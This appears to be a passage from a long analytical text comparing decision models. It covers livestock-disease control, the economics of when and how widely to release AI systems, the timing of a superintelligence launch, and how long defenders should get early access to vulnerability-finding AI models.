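Models of livestock disease show what happens when people have different goals. *Decision-making for foot-and-mouth disease control* (Probert, Shea and colleagues, 2016) compared five independently developed models of an imaginary outbreak among 7,837 farms in Cumbria, in north-west England. It considered seven ways to control the outbreak, including killing animals only on infected farms, killing all those within 3 km (ring culling), and vaccinating cattle within 3 km or 10 km. Vaccinated cattle could live out their normal lives or be slaughtered later. Some countries prefer slaughter because it can help them regain access to export markets.

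The researchers judged each option by the length of the outbreak, the number of animals killed, and the cost of vaccine and compensation. They summarised each measure in five ways, such as by its median or its chance of exceeding a threshold, which gave 15 possible objectives.

In most of the models that included it, ring culling did very well at shortening the median outbreak but poorly on cost and the number of animals killed. An exporter waiting for a trade ban to end might therefore want ring culling, while a farmer with healthy animals nearby would not. In one model, vaccinating within 10 km did well at shortening the outbreak whether the cattle lived or went to slaughter, but the median cost was £2.97 million if they lived and £125.51 million if they were slaughtered.

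The choice of summary statistic also mattered. Killing animals only on infected farms had a fairly low median cost, but in most models it carried a high risk of a very expensive outbreak. People could therefore choose differently from the same simulations, depending on whether they wanted a low typical cost or wanted to avoid a disaster.

Vaccinating within 10 km and letting the cattle live avoided most of these conflicts, because it did well in all five models and on all three measures. Agreement across all three measures is closer to robust advice than agreement on one would be, but the cost figures left out lost exports, which can be the largest cost of an outbreak.

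Disagreements between the models were also useful. Ring culling shortened outbreaks in all but one of the models that included it. When the modellers discussed the exception, in which culling did badly, they realised that this model, unlike the others, did not restrict the movement of animals around the culled farms. The benefit of culling probably depended on those restrictions. Probert and colleagues point out that such differences are more informative when teams have worked independently, because independent teams are more likely to represent the disease in different ways.

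### When teams share an error

Agreement between teams is weaker evidence if they have copied the same mistake. Suppose each of five teams has a 20% chance of overlooking a particular danger. If their oversights are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If they all rely on the same source and miss the danger only when that source omits it, the chance is still 20%, and their agreement adds no evidence beyond one team's result.

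Teams often share sources or assumptions. The ASSURANCE teams drew on a common list of failure databases, and the organisers of the COVID-19 study told every group to assume that schools stayed closed and nobody traced contacts. A common brief makes results comparable, but comparing them cannot reveal an error in the brief. If several teams had analysed hurricane seeding with the same bell curve for natural changes in wind, they would all have misread the evidence from Hurricane Debbie.

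### Whether AI release meets the conditions for a stable ranking

In these studies, rankings were most stable when the models shared a well-understood mechanism, the options differed mainly in degree, and all teams used the same objective. Decisions about releasing AI systems only partly meet these conditions.

Epidemiologists agree that infections spread through contact, even if they disagree about how fast. Analysts of AI know some comparable facts. For example, users can remove a model's safeguards if they have its weights. But analysts have no similarly well-tested account of how many people would then misuse the model, how many would succeed, or how well others could defend themselves.

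The release options lie roughly along one scale, from less access to more. If teams consider only the harm that people could do with this model, they will probably agree that public release is the most dangerous option and holding back the least. They could still dispute this order if outside researchers would find and fix flaws in a released model, or if users would otherwise turn to a rival's less safe one. As with reopening workplaces, the options that risk more harm also offer more benefit.

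An agreed objective is even harder to find. A developer may care about revenue, a government about national security, and a hospital about having a model it can run privately. They may also measure harm from different baselines.

The running example shows why agreement about the order of harms is not enough. Suppose three teams accept the 10% probability of danger and the original benefits, and no test is available. They estimate the harm from publicly releasing a dangerous model at 10, 100 and 1,000 respectively, and all three think limited access would cause a tenth as much harm.

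| Harm from public release if dangerous | Public release | Limited access | Hold | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 3.5 | 0 | Public release |
| 100 | −1 | 2.6 | 0 | Limited access |
| 1,000 | −91 | −6.4 | 0 | Hold |

The teams rank the options in the same order for both harm and benefit, but each recommends a different option. Their estimates differ by a factor of 100. At the ammonia plant, estimates for four of the 11 accidents still differed by more than that after the engineers had shared their inputs.

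If the developer thinks each team is equally likely to be right, public release is worth −28 on average, limited access −0.1 and holding 0, so the developer should hold the model back. If it could learn which team was right before choosing, the expected value would rise to (8 + 2.6 + 0) / 3, or about 3.5. All of the value of information here comes from learning the size of the harm, because the developer has to weigh that harm against benefits that stay the same. In the Ebola models, learning the size of the epidemic provided only 12% of the value of information, because every measure aimed to reduce the same cases.

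## Economic models of when to release AI

The three teams in the last example disagreed about the size of the harm, but economists who agree on the payoffs and probabilities can still reach opposite conclusions about releasing AI. This happens because they make different assumptions about how people discover that a system is harmful and whether anyone can withdraw it afterwards. The running example leaves out both questions because its developer chooses once and never acts on what happens next.

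Most of these models describe the choice of a social planner, an imaginary decision maker who controls how fast a technology spreads and wants the best result for society. Economists use the planner's choice as a standard for judging what companies would do if left alone.

### Learning from the passage of time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives at a random date and damages every sector using the technology. The damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. Some sectors can then go back to the old technology, but others cannot. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.

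Each year without a disaster makes the planner more optimistic. In the paper's numerical example, the planner starts with a 20% probability that a disaster is coming, and such a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

If both technologies suit every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

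N − O > p × λ × η × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1) × N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is this year's gain from switching, where N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technology. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck with the new technology. It is the product of the probability that a disaster is coming (p), the yearly rate at which it would arrive (λ), the chance that the sector could not switch back (η) and the value of everything the sector would then lose. D is the damage as a multiple of N, ρ is the planner's discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the two technologies.

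Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4%, the old technology's growth at 2% and the chance of getting stuck at one half. They vary the damage from one to five times a sector's output and try two growth rates for the new technology. The first two rows below come from putting their numbers into the formula, and the last gives their own results.

| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
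|---|---|---|
| First sectors switch | after 18 years | after 9 years |
| Sectors that have switched by year 30 | 29% | 14% |
| All sectors have switched | after about 40 years | after almost 60 years |

A faster-growing technology should start spreading sooner but take longer to reach the most dangerous sectors. It should take longer partly because faster growth also makes the damage after a disaster grow faster, and partly because it makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. As the new technology's growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption at any given date falls to zero.

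Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should be gradual, slow at first and faster later. Learning is the reason to wait, and adoption is gradual because sectors differ in the damage they face. Each sector switches completely once its gain exceeds the expected cost, so if all sectors faced the same damage, they would all wait and then switch at the same time.

Companies would switch sooner than the planner, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also switch in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform might adopt the technology early. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but the regulator would need to know the damage in every sector. A cruder policy is to ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some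 ban of this kind is better than no regulation, as long as companies ignore part of the damage in every sector.

All of this assumes that the disaster's arrival does not depend on how many sectors use the technology, so a society that had not adopted it at all would learn at the same rate whether it was disastrous. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption mostly for simplicity and suggest early experiments in a few sectors as a topic for future work.

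### Four versions of one decision

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows how much a model's advice depends on that assumption. In its two-period model, the planner chooses a scale of use between 0 and 1 in each period. Each unit of use brings a benefit and, if the system is harmful, damage greater than that benefit.

With learning by deployment, using a harmful system reveals the harm during the first period with a probability equal to the scale of use, so half-scale use reveals it half the time. With learning by testing, which Gans calls "lab learning", a laboratory detects harm with a fixed probability, whether or not anyone is using the system. Neither method ever flags a harmless system as harmful.

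Gans uses algebra, but a numerical example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose the benefit is 1 and the damage is 3, so full-scale use of a harmful system loses 2 per period. Second-period payoffs are worth 0.9 times as much as first-period payoffs, and the test detects harm half the time. A planner who could learn nothing would release the system fully if the probability of harm was below one third, and would never release it otherwise.

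Suppose that the probability of harm is 40%. Full release then has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2 in the first period. With learning by deployment, however, full-scale use is certain to expose a harmful system. If the planner can withdraw it, use continues only in the 60% of cases in which the system is harmless:

−0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.34

The planner should release the system fully, accepting a loss at first in order to learn.

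With learning by testing, an early release would lose 0.2 and teach the planner nothing extra, so the planner should hold the system back while the laboratory works. Of 100 such systems, 40 are harmful and the test catches 20 of them. It clears the other 80, of which 20 are harmful, so the probability of harm after a clean result is 25%. Release is then worth 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.25, and the whole plan is worth

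0.9 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.18

The answer is the same whether or not release is reversible, because the planner releases nothing until the test is over.

The remaining case combines learning by deployment with irreversible release. A planner who releases at scale x and then discovers harm must continue at that scale. If the planner expands to full scale after a quiet first period, the expected value for a probability of harm p is

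V(x) = x(1 − 3p) + 0.9 × [(1 − 3p) + 2px − 2px²]

The first term is the first-period payoff. Inside the brackets, 1 − 3p is the value of full-scale use without learning, 2px is the loss the planner avoids by discovering harm before expanding, and 2px² is the part of that loss that continues because the planner cannot undo the first release.

At 40%, this comes to −0.18 + 0.52x − 0.72x², which is negative for every x. Releasing at less than a quarter of full scale does not help either, because a quiet period would leave the probability of harm above one third and the planner still would not expand, so the best choice is never to release.

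At a 30% chance of harm, full release gains 0.1 in the first period. If release is reversible, the planner should take that gain under either kind of learning. If release is irreversible and learning comes from testing, there is a 15% chance that the test finds harm after the planner can no longer withdraw the system. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.15 × 2 = 0.27, more than the 0.1 gained, so the planner should wait. If release is irreversible and learning comes from deployment, the value of releasing at scale x is V(x) = 0.09 + 0.64x − 0.54x², which is highest at x = 0.64/1.08, or about 59% of full scale.

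| How people learn | Can the planner withdraw the system? | Best choice at 30% | Best choice at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By deployment | Yes | Release fully (0.73) | Release fully (0.34) |
| By testing | Yes | Release fully (0.46) | Hold, release if clean (0.18) |
| By deployment | No | Release to 59% (0.28) | Never release (0) |
| By testing | No | Hold, release if clean (0.36) | Hold, release if clean (0.18) |

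These results follow directly from the payoffs. The 2024 review draft contains algebra errors. Its printed formula for irreversible learning by deployment would give 77% of full scale instead of 59% in the first column of results, and 31% instead of 0% in the second.

Gans's main conclusions still hold. Learning by deployment favours faster release if the planner can reverse it. If the planner can't, learning makes an optimistic planner more cautious. At 30%, for example, the planner chooses less than full release, but would release the system fully if it could learn nothing. Learning can also make a mildly pessimistic planner bolder. At 35%, the best choice is to release to about 46% of full scale, whereas without learning it would be not to release at all.

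With these payoffs, the structure of the model affects the best decision only when the probability of harm is between 21% and 50%. Below that range, full release is best in all four versions, and above it, no release is best in all four. Within the range, a planner who knew the probability exactly would still need to know which version was right. Small errors in the probability can also change the best decision. With irreversible learning by deployment, the best first release is 42% of full scale when the probability of harm is 37%, and zero when it is 38%.

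### How much use reveals

The comparison gives deployment an advantage, because full release always exposes a harmful system, while the test misses half of them. If full release also exposed harm only half the time, reversible release at a 40% probability of harm would be worth −0.2 + 0.18 = −0.02, and the planner should not release at all. If instead the test were perfect, holding and testing would be worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, more than the 0.34 from releasing and watching. So at 40%, the case for learning by deployment depends on real use revealing more than laboratory testing does.

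Gans argues that laboratories can measure the direct effects of a system, but not how people will adapt to it over several years. Generative AI might at first demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, then help them later through personal tutoring. A short trial could therefore lead a regulator to delay a useful product. Testing works better for products that behave the same way in use as in the laboratory, as many drugs and building materials do.

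He is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, which a society can respond to after they occur. The argument for releasing a system to see what happens does not apply to a disaster that leaves nobody able to respond.

Linking discovery to the scale of use also makes small trials look bad. At a 40% probability of harm, even a reversible trial must reach about 35% of full scale to break even. But a few hundred security researchers looking for flaws may find more than the same number of ordinary users would, so limited access could reveal much more than its scale suggests.

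The advice in the running example changes if the developer can learn from a release and reverse it. Suppose the example's payoffs cover one period, payoffs in a second period are weighted by 0.9, and one period of public service always reveals a dangerous model, which the developer then switches off. Public release without a test, which used to lose 1 on average, is now worth −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.1. Limited access in both periods is worth only 4.9 if it reveals nothing. The developer could also start with limited access and open the model to everyone if no danger appears in the first period. This plan is better than immediate public release if limited access exposes at least 60% of dangerous models, a detection rate that the original example did not include.

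Economists disagree about how to classify beta tests, which companies run before general release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) study these tests in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Gans places their work close to learning by testing, because a beta test does not require real adoption. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, list it under learning by deployment. Both descriptions are reasonable, since a beta test involves real use, but the scale of that use can be close to zero.

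Guerreiro and his colleagues focus more on whether a company will test enough and act on the results. A company that does not pay for harm to others has too little reason to do either. They find that compulsory testing alone is not enough, but that combining it with liability for harm comes close to the best result for society when tests are cheap. This incentive problem cannot arise in Gans's model, because the planner who sees the evidence also bears all the damage.

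### A limit on the speed of scaling

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a company decides over time how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back. It learns both from scaling and from waiting, and the two kinds of learning can interact. For example, a side effect of early use may become visible only years later, or new research may lead the company to reinterpret an earlier incident.

The company also wants to scale further than is good for society, either because it ignores some of the harm or because it receives a large share of the gains. A regulator has to control the company without knowing what the company will learn, so it looks for the rule that gives society the best result in the worst case.

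Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit achieves this. At each date, the regulator caps the technology's scale at the level it would choose itself, given only its own information, and it revises the cap as it learns more. The company can scale more slowly without penalty. In Gans's irreversible case with a 30% probability of harm, the cap would be about 59% of full scale in the first period and would rise to 100% in the second if no harm had appeared.

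The proof has two parts. First, no rule can guarantee more than the value of the regulator's own plan, because the company might know nothing that the regulator does not, and then no rule can do better than that plan. Second, the speed limit always achieves at least that value. If the company scales right up to the limit, it carries out the regulator's plan. If it stays below the limit, it has either learned something discouraging or expects to learn something worth waiting for. Because the company is keener to scale than society is, any slowdown it chooses for these reasons is at least as good for society.

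*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), an earlier paper that covers only learning by deployment, shows that a tax gives no such guarantee. Suppose a company pays a tax that rises steadily with the scale of its technology. Each step without an accident could make the company just optimistic enough to pay and continue, even though a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. In the worst case, the harm to society is unbounded. A hard limit prevents this because it applies however optimistic the company becomes.

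Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. Both results cover a very wide range of ways in which the company might learn, but they still depend on several assumptions:

- The technology is either good or bad. More of a good technology is always better, and more of a bad one is always worse.
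- There is one company, with no rivals, and it can never scale the technology back.
- The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and both start from the same probability that the technology is good.
- The company is never more cautious than society would want.
- The regulator can observe the scale of the technology and enforce the limit.
- The regulator knows how the technology would affect society in each case and how its own information will develop, since it needs both to calculate the limit.

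The last assumption is particularly important because the guarantee protects the regulator against what it does not know about the company, but not against errors in its own model. In Gans's irreversible case, a regulator who puts the probability of harm at 30% would set the first limit at 59% of full scale, and one who puts it at 40% would set it at zero. The theorem justifies each limit under the assumptions of the regulator who set it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the level of the limit and the choice of who sets it to democratic debate.

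### Launching superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies similar reasoning to the decision of when to launch an AI far more capable than any human. In his model, a failed launch kills everyone, while a successful one leads to cures for disease and ageing. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view, he argues, launching superintelligence resembles risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

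His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability x therefore increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

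A second model allows waiting. Safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, but people continue to die in the meantime. Setting the gain from another moment of research equal to the loss from another moment of ordinary deaths gives a simple rule, which is to launch once the remaining risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the present death rate (1/40 a year), m₁ is the death rate after success (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. The starting risk does not appear in the formula, so it affects how long people should wait but not the risk they should accept at the end. The table applies Bostrom's formulas to several cases.

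| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In most of these cases the wait is shorter than ten years. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that waiting reduces the danger and that people cannot always undo a mistake, yet they find that full adoption should take decades. The models differ mainly in what people lose by waiting. A year's delay means losing some economic growth in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, while in Bostrom's it gives each person a 2.5% chance of dying before a launch that might have given them centuries of life.

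Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. Discounting future years generally lengthens the wait, but can shorten it if life after a launch would be much better than life now. Aversion to risk also lengthens the wait. In another version, safety research progresses fastest just after developers have built the system, because they can then study it directly. The best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is then often to build the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

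One version adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A single test does little to distinguish moderate risks, since a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. Repeated failures identify very dangerous systems. The best plan becomes a rule for responding to test results instead of a fixed launch date, with an earlier launch if the system keeps passing.

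### What changes when future people count

The 97% threshold depends heavily on whose lives the model includes. Suppose the planner also values people who have not yet been born, and gives their lives a total value of F years for each person alive today. Extinction would destroy all of that value. Assume for simplicity that a successful launch neither adds to it nor reduces it. Launching immediately is then better than never launching if the risk is below

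1,360 / (1,400 + F)

If F is zero, this gives Bostrom's 97%. With the same assumptions about the technology, the threshold falls to 49% if F is 1,400, so that all future people together count as much as present people would after a successful launch. It is about 9% if F is 14,000 and about 1% if F is 140,000.

The change affects the timing too. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk of a launch against the risk that something else will destroy humanity first. The same steps as before show that humanity should launch when the launch risk falls to h/(h + r), where h is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes and r is the yearly rate at which safety research reduces the launch risk. If h is 0.1% and r is 5%, humanity should launch when the risk reaches about 2%, compared with 32% in Bostrom's model. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait is about 64 years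 instead of 9. Binder, too, found that risks of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept more.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström raises several objections to Bostrom's analysis, the first being that it considers only existing people. He adds that most of the analysis measures welfare instead of what people want. He expects most people would be appalled at the idea of accepting even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a very long life. He also objects that the paper leaves out consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence.

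Other critics noticed a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, killing 96% of humanity for certain would be acceptable under the simple model if it gave everyone else 1,400 years of life. The model would also score this no better than a 96% chance of extinction, even though the remaining 4% could have children and rebuild.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that, given its assumptions, a launch would increase life expectancy at a risk of up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that the model ignores factors that his later models include, and that the person-affecting view is one part of a more complex position rather than his considered view of the whole question. The paper itself states that its analysis does not support any particular policy.

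This is a fair account of what the simple model shows, but it does not fully answer the objection. The later models add discounting, risk aversion and testing, but all still count only existing people, so they cannot show how far the advice depends on that choice. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned a second analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction, but left it out because the text was already long. He also advises readers not to dwell on the specific numbers.

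A further objection is that medicine might lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom finds that this would justify longer waits, but he does not estimate how likely it is. If safety research reduces the risk by 5% a year, doubling people's remaining life expectancy to 80 years through ordinary medical progress would lower the acceptable risk at launch from 32% to 18%.

### Conclusions that survive a change of model

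The models disagree on whether to hurry or wait. Gans reaches both answers with the same payoffs, and Bostrom's answer depends on which people he counts. A few narrower conclusions are more robust.

The ability to withdraw a system never makes a planner worse off. In all four versions of Gans's model, reversible release is worth at least as much as irreversible release for each kind of learning, because a planner who can withdraw a system can also choose not to, just as they can ignore free information. But reversibility also makes early release more attractive, so it isn't simply an argument for caution.

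Plans that respond to evidence also do better in these models than plans with fixed dates. Gans's planner stops after discovering harm, Acemoglu and Lensman's planner waits for the probability of disaster to fall, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit changes as the regulator learns.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies will tend to move too fast, and so do Koh and Sanguanmoo. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both papers assume that companies bear too little of the harm or receive too much of the gain. The assumption is plausible, but the models cannot confirm it.

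A developer can partly choose which version of Gans's model applies to it, since it can withdraw a service but not published weights. When the probability of harm in his model is 40%, a developer that can learn only from deployment should release the service fully but never start by publishing the weights. If the service then runs without incident, publishing them may become reasonable. However, some misuse is possible only with the weights, so a service's safe record would provide little evidence about that danger.

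## Models of a single developer's release choice

In the economic models, a planner controls a whole technology. In other models, as in the running example, one developer controls one finished AI model. The most detailed of these is in *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), which considers an AI model that is good at finding security flaws in software. Because such a model is useful both to people who repair flaws and to people who exploit them, the paper examines how long only the repairers should have it.

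### A head start for defenders

The idea comes from how security researchers handle software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and allows 90 days for a repair before telling the public. This protects users only if attackers don't find the same flaw in the meantime. AI models make flaws much easier to find, so Landolt and colleagues propose delaying attackers' access to the AI model instead.

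The decision model is a game that lasts 48 weeks. The developer moves first by committing to a release plan. It can release the AI system to everyone at once, give it to defenders alone for a chosen number of weeks before releasing it to everyone, or withhold it from both defenders and attackers for the whole game (an embargo). A defender and an attacker then race, and each can attempt one step on one flaw per week.

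The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch gradually over nine weeks. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then use it every week. Once the defender ships a patch, the attacker can also take a shortcut by comparing the old and new versions of the software. Shipping always succeeds, but every other preparatory step succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's AI model.

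A week of attacks does damage of 1, multiplied by the share of users who have not yet installed the patch. The attacker wants to do as much damage as possible and the defender wants to prevent it. Landolt and colleagues solve this race backwards from the last week, as an analyst solves a decision tree, and repeat the calculation for every plan the developer could choose. The developer then picks the plan with the highest payoff:

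payoff = defender welfare − c × weeks of delay

Defender welfare is the negative of the damage, minus a small penalty for each step the defender attempts. The delay cost, c, is the developer's loss from withholding the model from the public for another week.

### Estimating the speed of the race

Nobody has measured how often each step succeeds in a week, so Landolt and colleagues asked a panel of five AI personas, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, to estimate the probabilities from benchmark results and developers' own documentation. All five personas ran on the same AI model, GPT-5.1, so they may share the same errors, and their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

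The panel's average estimates for a single step range from 4% to 37% a week. The table converts them into the average time each side would need for one flaw, leaving out the attacker's shortcut.

| AI model that both sides use | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
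| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

If the attacker and defender both have Mythos Preview, the attacker is ready about three weeks before the patch ships. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the patch ships about a week and a half before the attacker is ready, so the defender's head start protects users.

Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer list of steps. But on the panel's figures, the defender finishes first with the two weakest models, although the steps don't change. The attacker's lead therefore also depends on the panel's judgement that AI has recently improved attack more than defence.

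### The recommended window

If both sides always have the same AI model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview increases the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and hardly changes defender welfare (−13.8 to −13.2). Keeping the attacker one generation behind raises defender welfare to −9.5. In this model, defender welfare depends much more on the difference between the two sides' tools than on how good the tools are.

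The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 without a public release. In the model of this case, the best window before public release is 24 weeks when the software has two flaws. Waiting that long improves defender welfare by 3.48 compared with immediate public release. Subtracting 0.05 for each week of delay, or 1.2 in total, leaves the developer with a net gain of 2.28.

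To test this advice, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 sets of success probabilities for each of four releases, using the averages and spread of the panel's answers. These calculations had only one flaw.

| New model (previous model) | Draws in which a head start is best | Median window | Average reduction in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (GPT-4o) | 87% | 25 weeks | 41% |
| Opus 4.5 (o4-mini) | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
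| Opus 4.6 (Opus 4.5) | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Mythos Preview (Opus 4.6) | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

The longest window is for o4-mini, the weakest of the four new models. Defenders with a weaker model need longer to finish a patch, and a week of attacks does the same damage whichever model the attacker has. The length of the window therefore depends more on how long defenders take to patch than on how dangerous the new model is.

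### What the 80% to 95% measures

The draws changed only the success probabilities, leaving fixed the delay cost, the number of flaws, the nine weeks users take to install a patch, and the structure of the game.

Part of the answer follows from that structure alone. An attacker with good tools can always imitate one with worse tools by doing nothing for some weeks, so taking the good tools away can never help the attacker. A longer window therefore never increases the damage, as long as the new AI model is at least as capable as the old one at every step. Apart from the small cost of the defender's own work, immediate public release can be the better choice only if the delay costs the developer more than the head start is worth.

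The result therefore depends heavily on the delay cost of 0.05. Landolt and colleagues chose this value from the range of costs for which an intermediate window is best. They found that range using an invented pair of AI models whose steps succeed 64% and 74% of the time, far more often than the panel estimated for any real model. They also varied the delay cost separately for Mythos Preview, and some head start remained best across all the costs they examined. This supports giving defenders a head start but does not establish how long it should be.

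To use the model, a developer would have to express the delay cost in money. If it expected to lose $100 million for each week of delay, a delay cost of 0.05 would mean that a week of attacks on one unpatched flaw did $2 billion of damage. With a delay cost above about 0.145, immediate public release would be better than the 24-week window, although a shorter window might be better than both.

Some draws may favour public release only because the older and newer models' probabilities were drawn independently, so the older model could come out better at writing exploits. On the panel's figures, the older model would come out better in about a third of draws for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the pair with the lowest share of draws favouring a head start, but in only 9% for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

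An embargo is very unlikely to be the best plan. It delays the developer by 48 weeks, the same as giving the model only to defenders for all 48 weeks, but leaves defenders with worse tools. An embargo could be the better plan if early users might leak or misuse the model, but the game doesn't include that risk.

The best window also depends on the number of flaws. For Mythos Preview, it is 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 with two. Landolt and colleagues modelled no more than three flaws because the calculation grows so quickly with each one added. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, and nobody knows how the best window would change with that many.

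Landolt and colleagues defend their main simplifications. The attacker in the game cares only about damage, so the model gives an upper bound on harm. The defender sees everything the attacker does, which is unrealistic, but they argue that the benefit comes from the difference in tools rather than from this knowledge. The 48-week limit isolates a single release. They also say the conversion from rounds of the game to calendar weeks is approximate, and that the model identifies a strategy, not a precise duration.

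The first defence is weaker than it seems. Overstating harm is cautious when estimating how bad things could get, but here it also overstates the benefit of delay. If real attackers did a third as much damage and the benefit fell in proportion, the 24-week window would be worth about 1.16 to defenders, slightly less than the 1.2 the developer would lose by waiting.

The game also leaves out rival developers, safeguards on the public version and repeated releases, which Landolt and colleagues list as future work. Repeated releases could change what the advice means, because a developer that finished a new model every 24 weeks and gave defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access to each one would keep the public permanently one generation behind.

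### Attackers who get the capability elsewhere

Attackers in the game cannot obtain the new capability until the developer releases it. In practice they might steal the weights, or use a rival's model that is just as good. Suppose there is a 5% chance at the end of each week that they gain equal access. The expected number of protected weeks in a 24-week window is then

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95²³ = (1 − 0.95²⁴) / 0.05 ≈ 14

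The developer still bears the full loss from 24 weeks of delay, which is 1.2. If the benefit to defenders shrinks in proportion to the protected weeks, it falls from 3.48 to about 2.1, still more than that loss. The window stops being worthwhile when attackers have about an 11% chance of catching up each week. These figures are rough because patches already installed continue to protect users after attackers catch up.

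In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models a developer choosing among four policies. The developer can keep access controlled, give selected defenders a head start and then publish the weights, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions. Meanwhile, attackers and ordinary defenders may find substitutes at different speeds. If attackers find them faster, withholding the AI model delays defenders more than the attackers it was meant to stop. This alone does not justify release, because publication also helps people who would never have found a substitute.

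The model gives a formula for the chance that selected defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the head start ends:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the yearly rate at which defenders deploy, λ is the yearly rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. If μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, a one-year head start works only 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would work hardly more often. With Commey's baseline rates of μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, a 24-week head start works about 58% of the time.

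The available evidence does not give these rates, but it suggests attackers may not have to wait long. Commey cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that, on cybersecurity tests, leading open-weight models perform comparably to closed models released four to seven months earlier. A 24-week window, about five and a half months, falls within that range.

On the baseline numbers, the best policy is a head start of 1.72 years, close to the model's two-year maximum. But its score of −1.067 is only slightly better than the −1.112 for publishing the weights immediately with safeguards. Commey then calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs, and repeated this with narrower and wider ranges for the inputs.

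| Best policy | Share of combinations (main ranges) |
|---|---|
| Publish weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Head start for defenders, then publish | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Publish weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations with the narrower ranges and in 32.3% with the wider ones, so the analyst's choice of ranges can change the share about fourfold. Commey warns that these shares are not probabilities. The same caution applies to the 80% to 95% in *The Oracle's Gambit*, which depends on how widely five AI personas disagreed.

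### How long to test when rivals are launching too

Another line of work comes from software engineering, where companies have long had to decide when to stop looking for bugs. *An adversarial risk analysis framework for software release decision support* (Soyer, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025) applies this work to a developer deciding when to release an AI system, given uncertain faults, various costs and competitors.

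Adversarial risk analysis advises one party by modeling its rival's decision. The analyst treats what the rival wants and knows as uncertain, and uses the model to derive how likely the rival is to launch at a given time. The bioterrorism assessment instead asked experts how likely attacks were.

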